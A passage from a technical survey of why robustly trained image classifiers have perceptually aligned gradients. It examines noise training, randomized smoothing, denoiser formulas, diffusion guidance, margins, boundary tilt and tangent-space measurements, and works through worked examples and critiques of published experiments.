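Randomized smoothing changes a finished classifier's predictions. If $F(x)$ is the probability it gives to a class, the smoothed version is $F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon F(x+\varepsilon)$ for Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. To find its gradient, write the average as an integral over the noisy copy $x+\varepsilon$. Then $x$ appears only in the Gaussian density, and differentiating that density multiplies it by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$:

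$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]}{\sigma^2} .$$

SmoothGrad, a visualization method from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradients $\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)$ over the noise to produce a saliency map. If $F$ has no jumps, this map is the gradient of the smoothed function $F_\sigma$, even though the unsmoothed classifier still makes the predictions.

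Dividing the gradient of $F_\sigma$ by $F_\sigma$ makes it easier to compare with the denoiser formula. The gradient of $\log F_\sigma$ is

$$\frac{\text{average of the noisy copies, weighted by } F \;-\; x}{\sigma^2} .$$

This also compares an average for one class with an average for all classes, but it averages over noisy copies of one image instead of possible clean images. Almost none of those copies are photographs. If $F$ responds arbitrarily to static, the weighted average can contain static too.

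The probabilities differ in the same way. A noisy image carries information about its label only through the clean image behind it, so

$$p_\sigma(y \mid \tilde x) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x) \,\big|\, \tilde x\big] .$$

The target of noise training is an average over the clean images that could have produced $\tilde x$, with weights that depend on how common each image is. Smoothing instead adds more noise to $\tilde x$ and ignores how common images are.

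In the two-image example, a classifier trained on clean data can put its threshold anywhere between −1 and 1 without making an error. The table gives results at 0 with $\sigma = 1$.

| Classifier | Probability of class 1 | Gradient of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for noisy data, classes equally common | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ideal for noisy data, class 1 nine times as common | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Threshold at 0, then smoothed | 0.50 | 0.80 |
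| Threshold at 0.9, then smoothed | 0.18 | 1.45 |

The noisy training data completely determine the first two results. The last two depend on where the classifier's threshold happened to fall, which smoothing does not correct. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that an ordinary network's gradients still highlighted an irrelevant pattern after being averaged over noise.

Smoothing does guarantee some robustness. In the form that Kaur and colleagues give, if the two highest smoothed probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

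$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this distance is about 0.64. The guarantee follows from a limit on how steep any smoothed function can be, and it holds for any $F$ with values between 0 and 1, however senseless. It therefore restricts the gradient's length and leaves its direction open, so this kind of robustness can't by itself explain why gradients are perceptually aligned.

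### Images from noise-trained networks

Kaur and colleagues combined noise training and smoothing. Their base network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, and they smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.5$ for their main experiments. To move an image towards a class, they took 300 steps, each along the class's logit gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. They repeated Santurkar and colleagues' experiments with adversarially trained networks, and the images again took on features of the target class but often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

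Under the denoiser account, it makes sense to combine training with noise and averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a 224 × 224 colour image typically has a Euclidean length of about 194. The base network trained on images with this much noise, so a clean photograph is unlike anything it trained on. Adding noise before computing each gradient makes the input resemble the training images, so the average is over gradients that training has shaped.

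Noise training covers points much further from a photograph than the 40 units that the images could move, whereas adversarial training stays close to it. But the noise goes in random directions, and it typically moves an image by only 0.5 in any one direction. The network has therefore had no direct training on images that have moved 40 units towards another class.

With $\sigma = 1$, the procedure tended to produce a single object of the target class, while with $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered the class's features across the picture. We would expect this from the formula, since strong noise hides small details and leaves only large shapes on which the denoisers' outputs can differ. But the comparison changed the noise in training and in smoothing together, so we can't tell which one caused the difference.

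Kaur and colleagues also varied the number of noisy copies per step. Images from a single copy looked slightly less developed, and using more than 20 made little difference. This suggests that training matters more than averaging, but it isn't a clean test, because if they drew new noise at each step, 300 steps would do a good deal of averaging anyway. They also did not show results for an ordinary network with smoothing alone.

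Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence on training, because they did not smooth their networks. They trained three classifiers with noise levels of 8, 16 and 24 out of 255, all about equally accurate on clean images, and generated images by following the gradient of a logit. It was hard to recognise anything in the images at the lowest noise level, but the shape of a ship was visible at the middle level, and cars, birds and ships were recognisable at the highest. Training with noise is therefore enough to produce the effect, although the images were still poor and Zhu and colleagues judged them only by eye.

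In the energy account, random noise and adversarial attacks both produce high-energy images near the data, but noise has to be stronger because its direction isn't chosen to raise the energy. If the reported noise levels are standard deviations, the strongest noise typically had an $\ell_2$ length of 5.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.7.

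The denoiser formula suggests another reason why training needs strong noise. At the clean image 1 in the two-image example, the ideal gradient is 0.24 for $\sigma = 1$ but only 0.003 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With weak noise the class is almost certain, so knowing the label barely changes the best guess. The loss is close to zero whatever the gradient's direction, so training does little to correct it.

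This is also a difficulty for the denoiser account. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 4 apart, the distance Yin and colleagues moved images to change their class. If these were the only possible images, noise of 24/255 would leave average odds of about $e^{900}$ to 1 in favour of the right one. Real classes contain many images, some ambiguous, so the true odds are far less extreme, but the class of most noisy photographs is presumably still clear at this noise level. The formula gives a perfect classifier's gradient, but over much of the data cross-entropy pushes a network only weakly towards it.

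### What diffusion guidance requires

Diffusion models provide a practical test of these gradients. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually, with a denoiser for each noise level. To steer the result towards class $y$, one can add a classifier's gradient at every step, a method called classifier guidance. Rearranging the denoiser formula shows why it works:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, y] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y \mid \tilde x) .$$

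An accurate classifier gradient turns a general denoiser into a denoiser for the class. The gradient has to be accurate at each noise level, so researchers usually train a separate classifier on noisy images, with the noise level as an extra input.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, compared a classifier trained on noisy images with one trained only on clean images. They call the noise-trained one "robust", meaning robust to noise. Both were small networks that recognised the attribute "female" in 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities. The clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of the diffusion model's 400 noise steps.

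To test the gradients, Vaeth and colleagues added the same noise pattern to an image at two neighbouring strengths and divided the change in the gradient by the change in the image. The clean-trained network's gradients were much less stable, which fits the denoiser account. But the test doesn't measure whether the gradients are accurate. A gradient that never changed would get a perfect score, and shrinking all gradients would also improve the score.

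An ordinary classifier can also provide guidance if the image is denoised first. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) start from the classifier's average output over possible clean images. Sampling those images would take a lot of computation, so they replace the average with the classifier's output at a single denoised image.

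How this changes the gradient follows from a second-order version of Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives. It implies that the matrix of derivatives of the ideal denoiser is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}[x \mid \tilde x]}{\sigma^2} ,$$

the remaining uncertainty about the clean image divided by the variance of the noise. By the chain rule, this matrix multiplies the classifier's gradient. If the data lie on a flat surface and the noise is weak, the uncertainty is about $\sigma^2$ in each tangent direction and zero in each normal one, so the matrix is the tangent projection $P_x$. An ideal denoiser placed in front of any classifier would therefore remove the normal part of its gradient. For such a combination, the off-manifold account and the denoiser account predict the same thing.

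In experiments by Vaeth and colleagues, denoising images before classifying them restored high accuracy on noisy images. It also made the gradients much more stable, though still less stable than those of the noise-trained classifier, possibly because the denoiser filters out only directions normal to the manifold and leaves any rapid fluctuations of the classifier along it. They got closer to the noise-trained classifier by also averaging the gradients over successive generation steps.

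Good guided images are only indirect evidence that a classifier's gradients are accurate. Sahu and colleagues point out that practitioners usually multiply the gradient by a factor above 1, which makes images more convincing but less varied. The exact formula uses a factor of 1.

### Does a low loss make the gradient accurate?

Noise training determines the right gradient in theory, but a network only approximates the ideal probabilities. Sahu and colleagues proved that a classifier's probabilities can be almost perfect while their gradients are badly wrong, and that limiting the classifier's slope and curvature prevents this.

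The true probabilities satisfy those limits because of the noise. If every clean image lies within a distance $R$ of the origin, so does every average of clean images, including the output of each denoiser. The two outputs can then differ by at most $2R$, so the ideal gradient can't be longer than $2R/\sigma^2$. The second-order formula limits the curvature in a similar way. A classifier trained on clean images has no such limit, because the true probabilities for clean images may jump from 0 to 1.

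The earlier bound on the gradient's squared error, of order $d\varepsilon$ for an excess cross-entropy of $\varepsilon^2$, also depends on the noise level and on how common the class is. In full, it is of order

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2\, p(y)}$$

for images with $d$ entries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\sigma$ multiplies this bound by four, so keeping the same accuracy requires an excess loss 16 times smaller. The bound is also weaker for rare classes. With a thousand equally common classes, it is a hundred times larger than with ten. Sahu and colleagues proved that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved in general, so gradients may converge much more slowly than probabilities even in smooth classifiers.

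This theorem averages over noisy images of class $y$. That suits guidance, where the image should come to look like a noisy member of the class. Kaur and colleagues instead turned photographs of other classes into images of class $y$, and the average doesn't cover the early steps of that process.

An experiment with handwritten digits varied the network's smoothness while keeping the training noise the same. Two classifiers were trained on noisy MNIST images, one using activation functions with continuous derivatives and the other using functions with kinks, such as ReLU. The smoother network reached 86.7% accuracy with a loss of 0.4013, and the other reached 86.1% with a loss of 0.4018. The smoother network had much smaller gradients and curvature. When each network guided a diffusion model, an independent classifier recognised more of the images guided by the smoother network as the intended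 digit.

This is a single pair of networks, but it shows that noise training and a low loss don't determine the quality of the gradients. The denoiser account therefore also has to assume that something keeps the network smooth. Noise training provides some of this smoothness, since weak noise acts like a gradient penalty, and the architecture may provide more. The adversarially trained classifier in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* also has an explicit training term for gradient alignment, which is meant to keep its gradients stable and meaningful.

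### Adversarial training without random noise

The denoiser formula doesn't apply to adversarial training, because Tweedie's formula requires Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. An adversarial perturbation depends on the image, its label and the network's current weights, so there is no fixed blurred distribution whose class probabilities the network could learn. Projected gradient descent often starts from a random point in the allowed ball, but it then moves to where the loss is high.

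In the two-image example, an attack of size 0.5 moves 1 to 0.5 and −1 to −0.5. The classes still don't overlap, and no training input falls between −0.5 and 0.5. The best classifier is certain of the label outside this gap and can give any output inside it, so the loss doesn't determine the gradient at 0. Gaussian noise fixed the gradient there at exactly 1 because it reaches every point. A larger attack doesn't help, because at size 1 both images can move to 0 and no classifier can be right about both.

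Adversarial training limits a classifier's steepness, as noise training does, but the theorem of Sahu and colleagues doesn't directly apply to it, because the theorem covers classifiers with a low loss on data with Gaussian noise. Something other than the denoiser formula would have to determine which smooth function an adversarially trained network learns in the gaps between classes.

One comparison suggests that noise training and adversarial training produce perceptually aligned gradients for the same reason. Kaur and colleagues replaced their noise-trained base network with one trained on adversarial attacks against the smoothed classifier. The guaranteed robustness was much better, but the images did not look very different. An explanation based only on Gaussian noise would account for the original network and, at best, part of the replacement's training, but not for the purely adversarially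 trained networks in which Tsipras and colleagues first saw the effect.

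## Margins and the alignment of gradients with the input

The denoiser formula applies only to Gaussian noise, and the earlier accounts all refer to where images lie or how common they are. Etmann and colleagues used only the margin, an image's distance from the decision boundary. They argued that moving the boundary away from an image makes the gradient more like the image, which would explain why a robust network's gradient map for a photo of a dog shows the dog's features.

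### The linear case

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x) = w^\top x$, so its gradient is $w$ at every image. A perturbation $e$ changes the output by $w^\top e$. For a given length, the change is largest when $e$ is parallel to $w$, and its size is then $\|w\|\|e\|$. The shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero therefore has length

$$m(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} ,$$

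which is the margin. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of a gradient with its image as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} .$$

Since the gradient is $w$, the two are equal. Both are the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of fixed length, the margin can grow only if the gradient turns towards the image or its negative.

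With $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the output is 10 and $w$ has length 5, so the alignment and the margin are both $10/5 = 2$. Neither could exceed the length of the image $x$, which is about 2.24.

Most classifiers also add a bias $b$ to the output. The margin becomes $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$, but the gradient doesn't change, so neither does the alignment. In the example, a bias of −5 lowers the margin to 1 and a bias of 40 raises it to 10, while the alignment stays at 2.

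The mismatch arises because alignment depends on which image counts as zero. The classifier with a bias of −5 can be written as $w^\top(x - x_0)$ with $x_0 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If we measure pixel values from $x_0$ instead of from black, the image becomes (1.4, 0.2), the bias disappears and the alignment is 1, equal to the margin. This shift doesn't change the classifier's decisions or its gradient. It doesn't change the margin either, because the image and the boundary move together.

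*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the problem on MNIST with two networks that compute the same function, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for values from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical, but their maps of the gradient multiplied by the input differ. The entries of that product sum to the numerator of the alignment. Etmann and colleagues acknowledged that alignment changes with shifts, normalization and the choice of colour space.

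### The bound for networks

A network with many classes changes its decision where another logit overtakes that of the predicted class $i$. If the logits were linear as far as the boundary, the margin would be

$$\tilde m(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|} .$$

The relevant gradient is therefore the difference $g = \nabla f_i - \nabla f_j$, where $j$ is the class that gives the minimum. We write $\alpha_g$ for the alignment of $g$ with the image. Adding the same function to every logit can change the alignment of a single logit's gradient, but it does not change $\alpha_g$.

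The identity between margin and alignment also holds for ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, each logit $f$ satisfies $f(ax) = a f(x)$ for positive $a$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ at $a = 1$ gives $f(x) = x^\top \nabla f(x)$. Substituting this for both logits turns the numerator of $\tilde m$ into $x^\top g$, so the linearised margin is exactly $\alpha_g$. Such networks are practical, since *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that removing the biases reduces accuracy only marginally.

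With biases, each logit has a second part:

$$f_i(x) = x^\top \nabla f_i(x) + \beta_i(x) .$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the logit's derivative with respect to it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses the same split to draw maps that include the biases' contributions. With $\beta = \beta_i - \beta_j$, the linearised margin is $|x^\top g + \beta|/\|g\|$, and the triangle inequality gives Etmann and colleagues' bound:

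$$\tilde m(x) \le \alpha_g(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|} .$$

A large margin therefore guarantees a large alignment only if the bias term is small. In the two-pixel example with a bias of −5, the margin is 1, the alignment is 2 and the bias term is 1. The bound guarantees only that the alignment is at least 1 − 1 = 0, which is uninformative. Most gradient maps show the gradient of a single logit instead of $g$. Using that gradient adds another error term, equal to the image's length times the distance between the two gradients after rescaling both to length 1.

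### Experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

Etmann and colleagues varied robustness by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient with different strengths. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with penalty weights from $10^4$ to $10^7$. For each network, they estimated the margins of 1,000 validation images using three attacks and the linearised formula.

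On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median margin, apparently more than proportionally. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off at a median linearised margin of about 2.4. On both datasets, the linearised margins closely followed those from the strongest kind of attack, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary was reliable.

Among individual MNIST images, those with larger margins had better-aligned gradients, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation in any of the networks. This is a serious gap, because the linear argument predicts that within one network, the images furthest from the boundary have the best-aligned gradients.

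The bias terms explain much of the difference between the datasets. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the median size of $x^\top g$ grew from about 40% to almost 100% of the median lead of the predicted class over its rival. On MNIST, this ratio was close to 100% until the margin reached 2.4, then fell below 50%. The alignment stopped rising at about the same point. Etmann and colleagues conjectured that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear. If so, alignment rose both because the margins grew and because margin and alignment became more closely linked.

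Adversarial training seems to have a similar effect. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries around CIFAR-10 test images in pixel space. In adversarially trained networks, the boundaries were further away and less curved. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or test accuracy.

Another result on ImageNet suggests that the gradients don't resemble the images in the ordinary sense. The median of $x^\top \nabla f_i/\|\nabla f_i\|$ was close to zero before taking absolute values, so about half of the gradients pointed away from their images. Because alignment is measured with the absolute value, a photograph and its negative count as equally good matches. Without biases, $x^\top g$ would equal the predicted class's lead, so it could never be negative.

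### How much resemblance a margin requires

Even where the identity holds exactly, realistic margins require very little alignment between the gradient and the image. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a typical size of 0.5 has a length of about 28. A margin of 0.5, the size of the Euclidean attacks in many of the experiments above, then requires a cosine of only 0.018 between image and gradient. For a gradient in a random direction, the absolute cosine averages about 0.014. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph and a margin of 3, the required cosine is about 0.015, which is seven times the chance level but still corresponds to an angle of 89 degrees.

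Measuring pixel values from grey instead of black would raise these cosines, but they would remain small, so something other than the margin must explain most of the resemblance that people see in photographs. The margin explains more of the resemblance on MNIST, where a digit's pixel vector typically has a length of about 9 and a margin of 2.4 therefore requires a cosine of about 0.27.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of whether a gradient makes sense. A missing stroke can distinguish a 3 from an 8, but the pixels where it is missing are black and contribute nothing to $x^\top \nabla f$. For the two-pixel image (1, 0), a gradient of (1, 0) has an alignment of 1, while a gradient of (1, 1), which is also nonzero at the black pixel, has an alignment of only 0.71.

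A map that copied the image would have the highest possible alignment but reveal nothing about the network's decision. Kim, Seo and Jeon point out that two older visualization methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce sharp maps by partly recovering the image in a way unrelated to the network's decisions.

One could test whether alignment causes robustness by training networks for alignment. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became more robust when trained to have gradients that resemble the input images. Etmann and colleagues proposed the penalty $\|x\|^2\|\nabla f\|^2 - (x^\top\nabla f)^2$, which is zero when image and gradient are parallel. But they warned that its first term also penalizes the gradient norm, so any gain in robustness might not come from the alignment.

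### Turning towards the difference between class means

A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient can't align with each image and can at best align with the class averages. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) analyses this case for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$.

The effect is easiest to derive for a linear classifier that has to withstand Euclidean attacks of size $\varepsilon$. The attack lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so the share of images classified correctly under attack is

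$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero and choosing a convenient scale for $w$ gives $\Sigma w + \varepsilon w/\|w\| = \mu$, or

$$w = (\Sigma + cI)^{-1}\mu , \qquad c = \frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|} .$$

If the pixels are uncorrelated, pixel $k$ has weight $\mu_k/(\sigma_k^2 + c)$. Without attacks, $c$ is zero and pixels with little variance get large weights. As the attacks get stronger, $c$ becomes large compared with the variances and the gradient turns towards $\mu$, the direction from one class mean to the other.

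In the table, $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and the pixels have variances of 1 and 0.01. The average margin is the average signed distance to the boundary, where the distance is negative for misclassified images.

| Attack size in training | Gradient, rescaled | Angle to $\mu$ | Average margin | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attacks of 0.13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 79° | 0.20 | 92 | 69 |
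| 0.13 | (1, 1) | 39° | 0.78 | 86 | 82 |
| 0.51 | (1, 0.2) | 5° | 1.00 | 85 | 81 |

The average margin equals $w^\top\mu/\|w\|$, which is the alignment of the gradient with the class mean. When the origin is halfway between the classes, Etmann and colleagues' linear argument therefore applies to the Gaussian model, with class averages in place of single images.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that for such data, no classifier does better under attack than the best linear one. The best classifier depends on the type of attack. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives it for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With uncorrelated pixels, its formula reduces the size of every entry of $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$, sets entries smaller than $\varepsilon$ to zero and then divides by the variances.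 In the example, an attack of size 0.13 gives the second pixel zero weight, which fits the very sparse gradients that Kim and colleagues saw in networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But the remaining pixels still get extra weight if their variance is low, so the gradient doesn't generally turn towards $\mu$.

Ilyas and colleagues' own theorem concerns a different kind of robust training. Their model fits a mean and a covariance to each class, while an adversary moves the images to make them less likely under the fit. The model still learns the true means, but its covariance becomes

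$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2} ,$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the attacks get stronger. This again mixes the covariance with the identity matrix. They proved that the largest possible angle between the gradient and $\mu$, over all choices of $\mu$, is smaller for the robust model. For variances of 1 and 0.01, this worst angle is 79 degrees for the ordinary model and 53 degrees for the robust one with $\lambda = 10$.

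In the Gaussian model, as in the flatness account, robust training removes any weight on directions without data. But the Gaussian model has no sharp division between tangent and normal directions. In this model, robust training also suppresses some directions that carry information about the label, such as the second pixel in the example, which lowers accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such directions exist in photographs. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. These labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on this data classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly. In a second version, the original class determined the new label, so the features a person can see were consistently paired with the wrong class. A new network trained on this data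 still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly. The perturbations that fool ordinary networks must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new images.

Some of the noise in an ordinary network's gradient accurately shows what the network uses, so not all of it is left over from the random initial weights.

The model explains less about the shapes in robust gradients. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every photograph, and the difference between the average dog and the average frog is a blur. The gradient maps that Tsipras and colleagues published, however, follow the edges of each image.

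### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the same geometry in terms of the boundary. They measured how far a linear classifier's weight vector deviates from the direction between the class means, and argued that a classifier can keep its accuracy even if its boundary tilts far in a direction where the data hardly vary.

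In the simplest case, the data vary along one coordinate $t$ and not at all along another, $n$. A weight vector of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to the data has the parts $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. On the data $n = 0$, so the output is $t\cos\theta$, and its sign is the same for every tilt below 90 degrees. The margin, however, shrinks from $|t|$ to $|t|\cos\theta$. The off-manifold fraction $\rho$ is $\sin^2\theta$, so

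$$m = |t|\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

At a tilt of 81 degrees, $\rho$ is 0.98 and the margin is 16% of its maximum. Maximising the margin removes the tilt and makes the gradient tangent to the data. In this case the margin, tilt and flatness accounts are equivalent.

If the data vary only slightly along $n$, tilting the boundary changes only a few predictions. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 along $t$ and one millionth of that along $n$, Tanay and Griffin calculated that increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the predictions.

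They then trained linear support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a large margin, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. With the strongest regularisation, the weight vector was 4 degrees from the direction between the class means and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle reached 83 degrees and the weights looked like random noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

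The noisy weights lay mostly in directions of low variance, but never in directions with no variance. A classifier can use a direction to fit unusual training images only if those images differ along it. Overfitting is therefore another source of noisy gradients, in addition to the stranded initial weights in the flatness account. Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting also explains the adversarial examples of deep networks. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is evidence against overfitting as the full explanation, because patterns that a network had overfitted wouldn't help it classify new images.

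Tanay and Griffin also found that regularisation prevents tilt only if it acts in pixel space. When they rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction before training, the best-performing classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but its weight vector in pixel space was perpendicular to the direction between the class means. This may be part of why weight decay, which acts on the weights in every layer, leaves the gradients of deep networks noisy. The robust objectives, by contrast, all measure perturbations in pixel space.

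Kim and colleagues extended the idea to adversarial training and conjectured that it removes tilt along directions of low variance. As evidence, they trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two elongated Gaussian clouds in the plane. With ordinary training, the boundary was tilted, so adversarial perturbations moved points away from the data. Training against attacks of size 0.25 reduced the tilt, and attacks of size 0.5 reduced it enough that the perturbations moved points of one class towards the other.

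Evidence from more complex networks is less direct. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) measured the angles at which straight lines from a test image cross a network's decision boundary. Lines to other test images crossed it obliquely, while lines to adversarial examples were closer to perpendicular. A tilted boundary would produce this pattern, and the paper cautiously suggests a link between obliqueness and vulnerability.

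Paiton and colleagues searched up to 50 perpendicular directions around each image and found that adversarial training usually made the mix of neighbouring classes more even, except for birds and ships. This fits less well with the idea that adversarial training makes the nearest boundary point lie towards the most similar class, because we might then expect a few similar classes to dominate an image's surroundings.

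Another limitation of removing tilt is that it makes a classifier ignore low-variance directions without making it reject images that have moved along them. Consistent with this, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that the inputs a network assigns to a concept vary mainly in directions unlike those in which natural images vary. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap between the two sets of directions was only slightly above chance.

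The tilt and flatness accounts make different predictions when the classes are separated along a direction of low variance. In the earlier example of two parallel lines with the same density along both, the difference between the class means is perpendicular to the lines. The Gaussian formula therefore gives a perpendicular gradient for any attack too weak to move a point halfway to the other line. There is no tilt for robust training to remove, and the off-manifold fraction stays at 1.

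## Measuring alignment with the manifold and with score estimates

The flatness account predicts that a robust network's gradient lies along the data manifold, while the density and energy accounts predict that it resembles a score. Testing these predictions on real photographs requires estimates of the manifold and the score, since neither is known. An autoencoder can estimate the manifold's tangent directions, and a diffusion model can estimate the score.

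### Tangent directions from a decoder

An autoencoder's decoder turns a short code $z$ of $k$ numbers into an image $G(z)$. A small change to one entry of the code moves the image in some direction in pixel space, and the resulting $k$ directions span the tangent space at that image. If they are the columns of a matrix $J$, the tangent projection is $P_x = J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$.

Suppose two-pixel images are generated by $G(z) = (z, z^2)$, so the manifold is a parabola. At $z = 1$ the tangent direction is $(1, 2)$. Projecting a gradient of $(3, 1)$ onto it gives $(1, 2)$, which has squared length 5. The gradient has squared length 10, so $\rho$ is 0.5. Bordt and colleagues use the ratio of lengths, which is $\sqrt{0.5}$ here, or about 0.71, so their tangent fractions look more favourable than the corresponding values of $\rho$.

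They used decoders in two ways. For handwritten digits, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST, decoded random codes into new digits and had another network label them. That network reproduced 96% of the original test labels. To filter out malformed digits, they kept each new one with a probability equal to the square of the labelling network's confidence. Every image in the resulting dataset, MNIST32, lies exactly on the surface that the decoder generates, so the tangent space at each image is known.

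This works less well for photographs, because a decoder needs a code almost as long as the image to generate convincing photographs, and if $k = d$ every vector is tangent. For CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, Bordt and colleagues instead passed the real images through an autoencoder and trained classifiers on its reconstructions. This lowers image quality, and they describe the CIFAR-10 pictures as blurry in the instructions for their user study.

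| Dataset | Numbers per image | Code length | Tangent fraction of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 (MNIST32 enlarged) | 65,536 | 10 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
| Retina photographs | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

The last column is $\sqrt{k/d}$. For the X-rays, Bordt and colleagues give 0.20, but the sizes they list imply 0.35. The difference affects their conclusion that even ordinary gradients are clearly better aligned than random vectors on every dataset. Their plot of the X-ray fractions ends at 0.40, so the gradients on that dataset may be no better aligned than random vectors, unless the decoder's surface has fewer dimensions than its code.

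### How far adversarial training turns the gradient

Adversarial training made the gradients more tangent on all four datasets for which Bordt and colleagues plotted the comparison. The increase was clearest on MNIST32, from 0.31 to 0.68. The attacks used in training there were very strong, with a Euclidean budget picked at random from 1, 4 and 8. A budget of 8 is close to the norm of a typical digit image.

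On the other datasets the fractions were much lower. The scales end at about 0.50 for CIFAR-10 and the retina photographs, which suggests that $\rho$ rarely fell below about 0.75 even in the robust networks. By this measure, a robust CIFAR-10 gradient is much more tangent than a random vector but still mostly off the manifold.

Image size may be part of the reason. MNIST256 has the same 10-dimensional manifold as MNIST32 but 64 times as many pixels, and ordinary networks had lower tangent fractions on it. Bordt and colleagues conjecture that alignment gets harder as the number of pixels grows relative to the manifold's dimension. However, they also used a larger network for the enlarged digits, which may have contributed to the difference.

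On MNIST32, the fraction was at chance at initialisation. In an ordinary network, it rose quickly during the first steps of training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. With adversarial training, it did not decline. The fraction also rose above chance in a network trained on random labels, so a network can pick up some of the manifold's structure without learning anything about the classes.

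The decline is hard to explain if off-manifold gradients are only a remnant of random initial weights, because a remnant should matter less as training proceeds. It fits better with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that ordinary training itself builds up fragile directions. But the fraction could also have fallen because the tangent part of the gradient shrank. Measuring the lengths of the tangent and off-manifold parts separately would show which happened.

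### What people saw in the maps

Thirty students, most of them new to machine learning, compared pairs of gradient-based maps without being told what the maps were. They could also say that the two maps were similar.

| Question | Maps compared | Average tangent fractions | Times chosen | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (CIFAR-10) | Gradient; gradient times image | 0.27; 0.43 | 36; 217 | 47 |
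| Which is more structured? (MNIST32) | Normal part; tangent part | 0; 1 | 0; 580 | 20 |
| Which is more structured? (MNIST32) | Two maps of the same image, chosen at random | 0.32; 0.38 | 143; 315 | 142 |

The second result is overwhelming, but it is stronger evidence about the tangent space than about gradients. Even a random tangent vector looks structured, so the tangent part of almost any map would probably have won. In the first task, multiplying the gradient by the image puts some of the image into the map, which could help people find the object whether or not the map is tangent.

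The third task is the most informative because its maps differed only slightly in tangent fraction, yet people still preferred the more tangent one about twice as often. But the maps came from different methods, so they may also differ in other visible ways. None of the three tasks had people compare an ordinary network's gradient with a robust one's, which is the comparison the theories are meant to explain.

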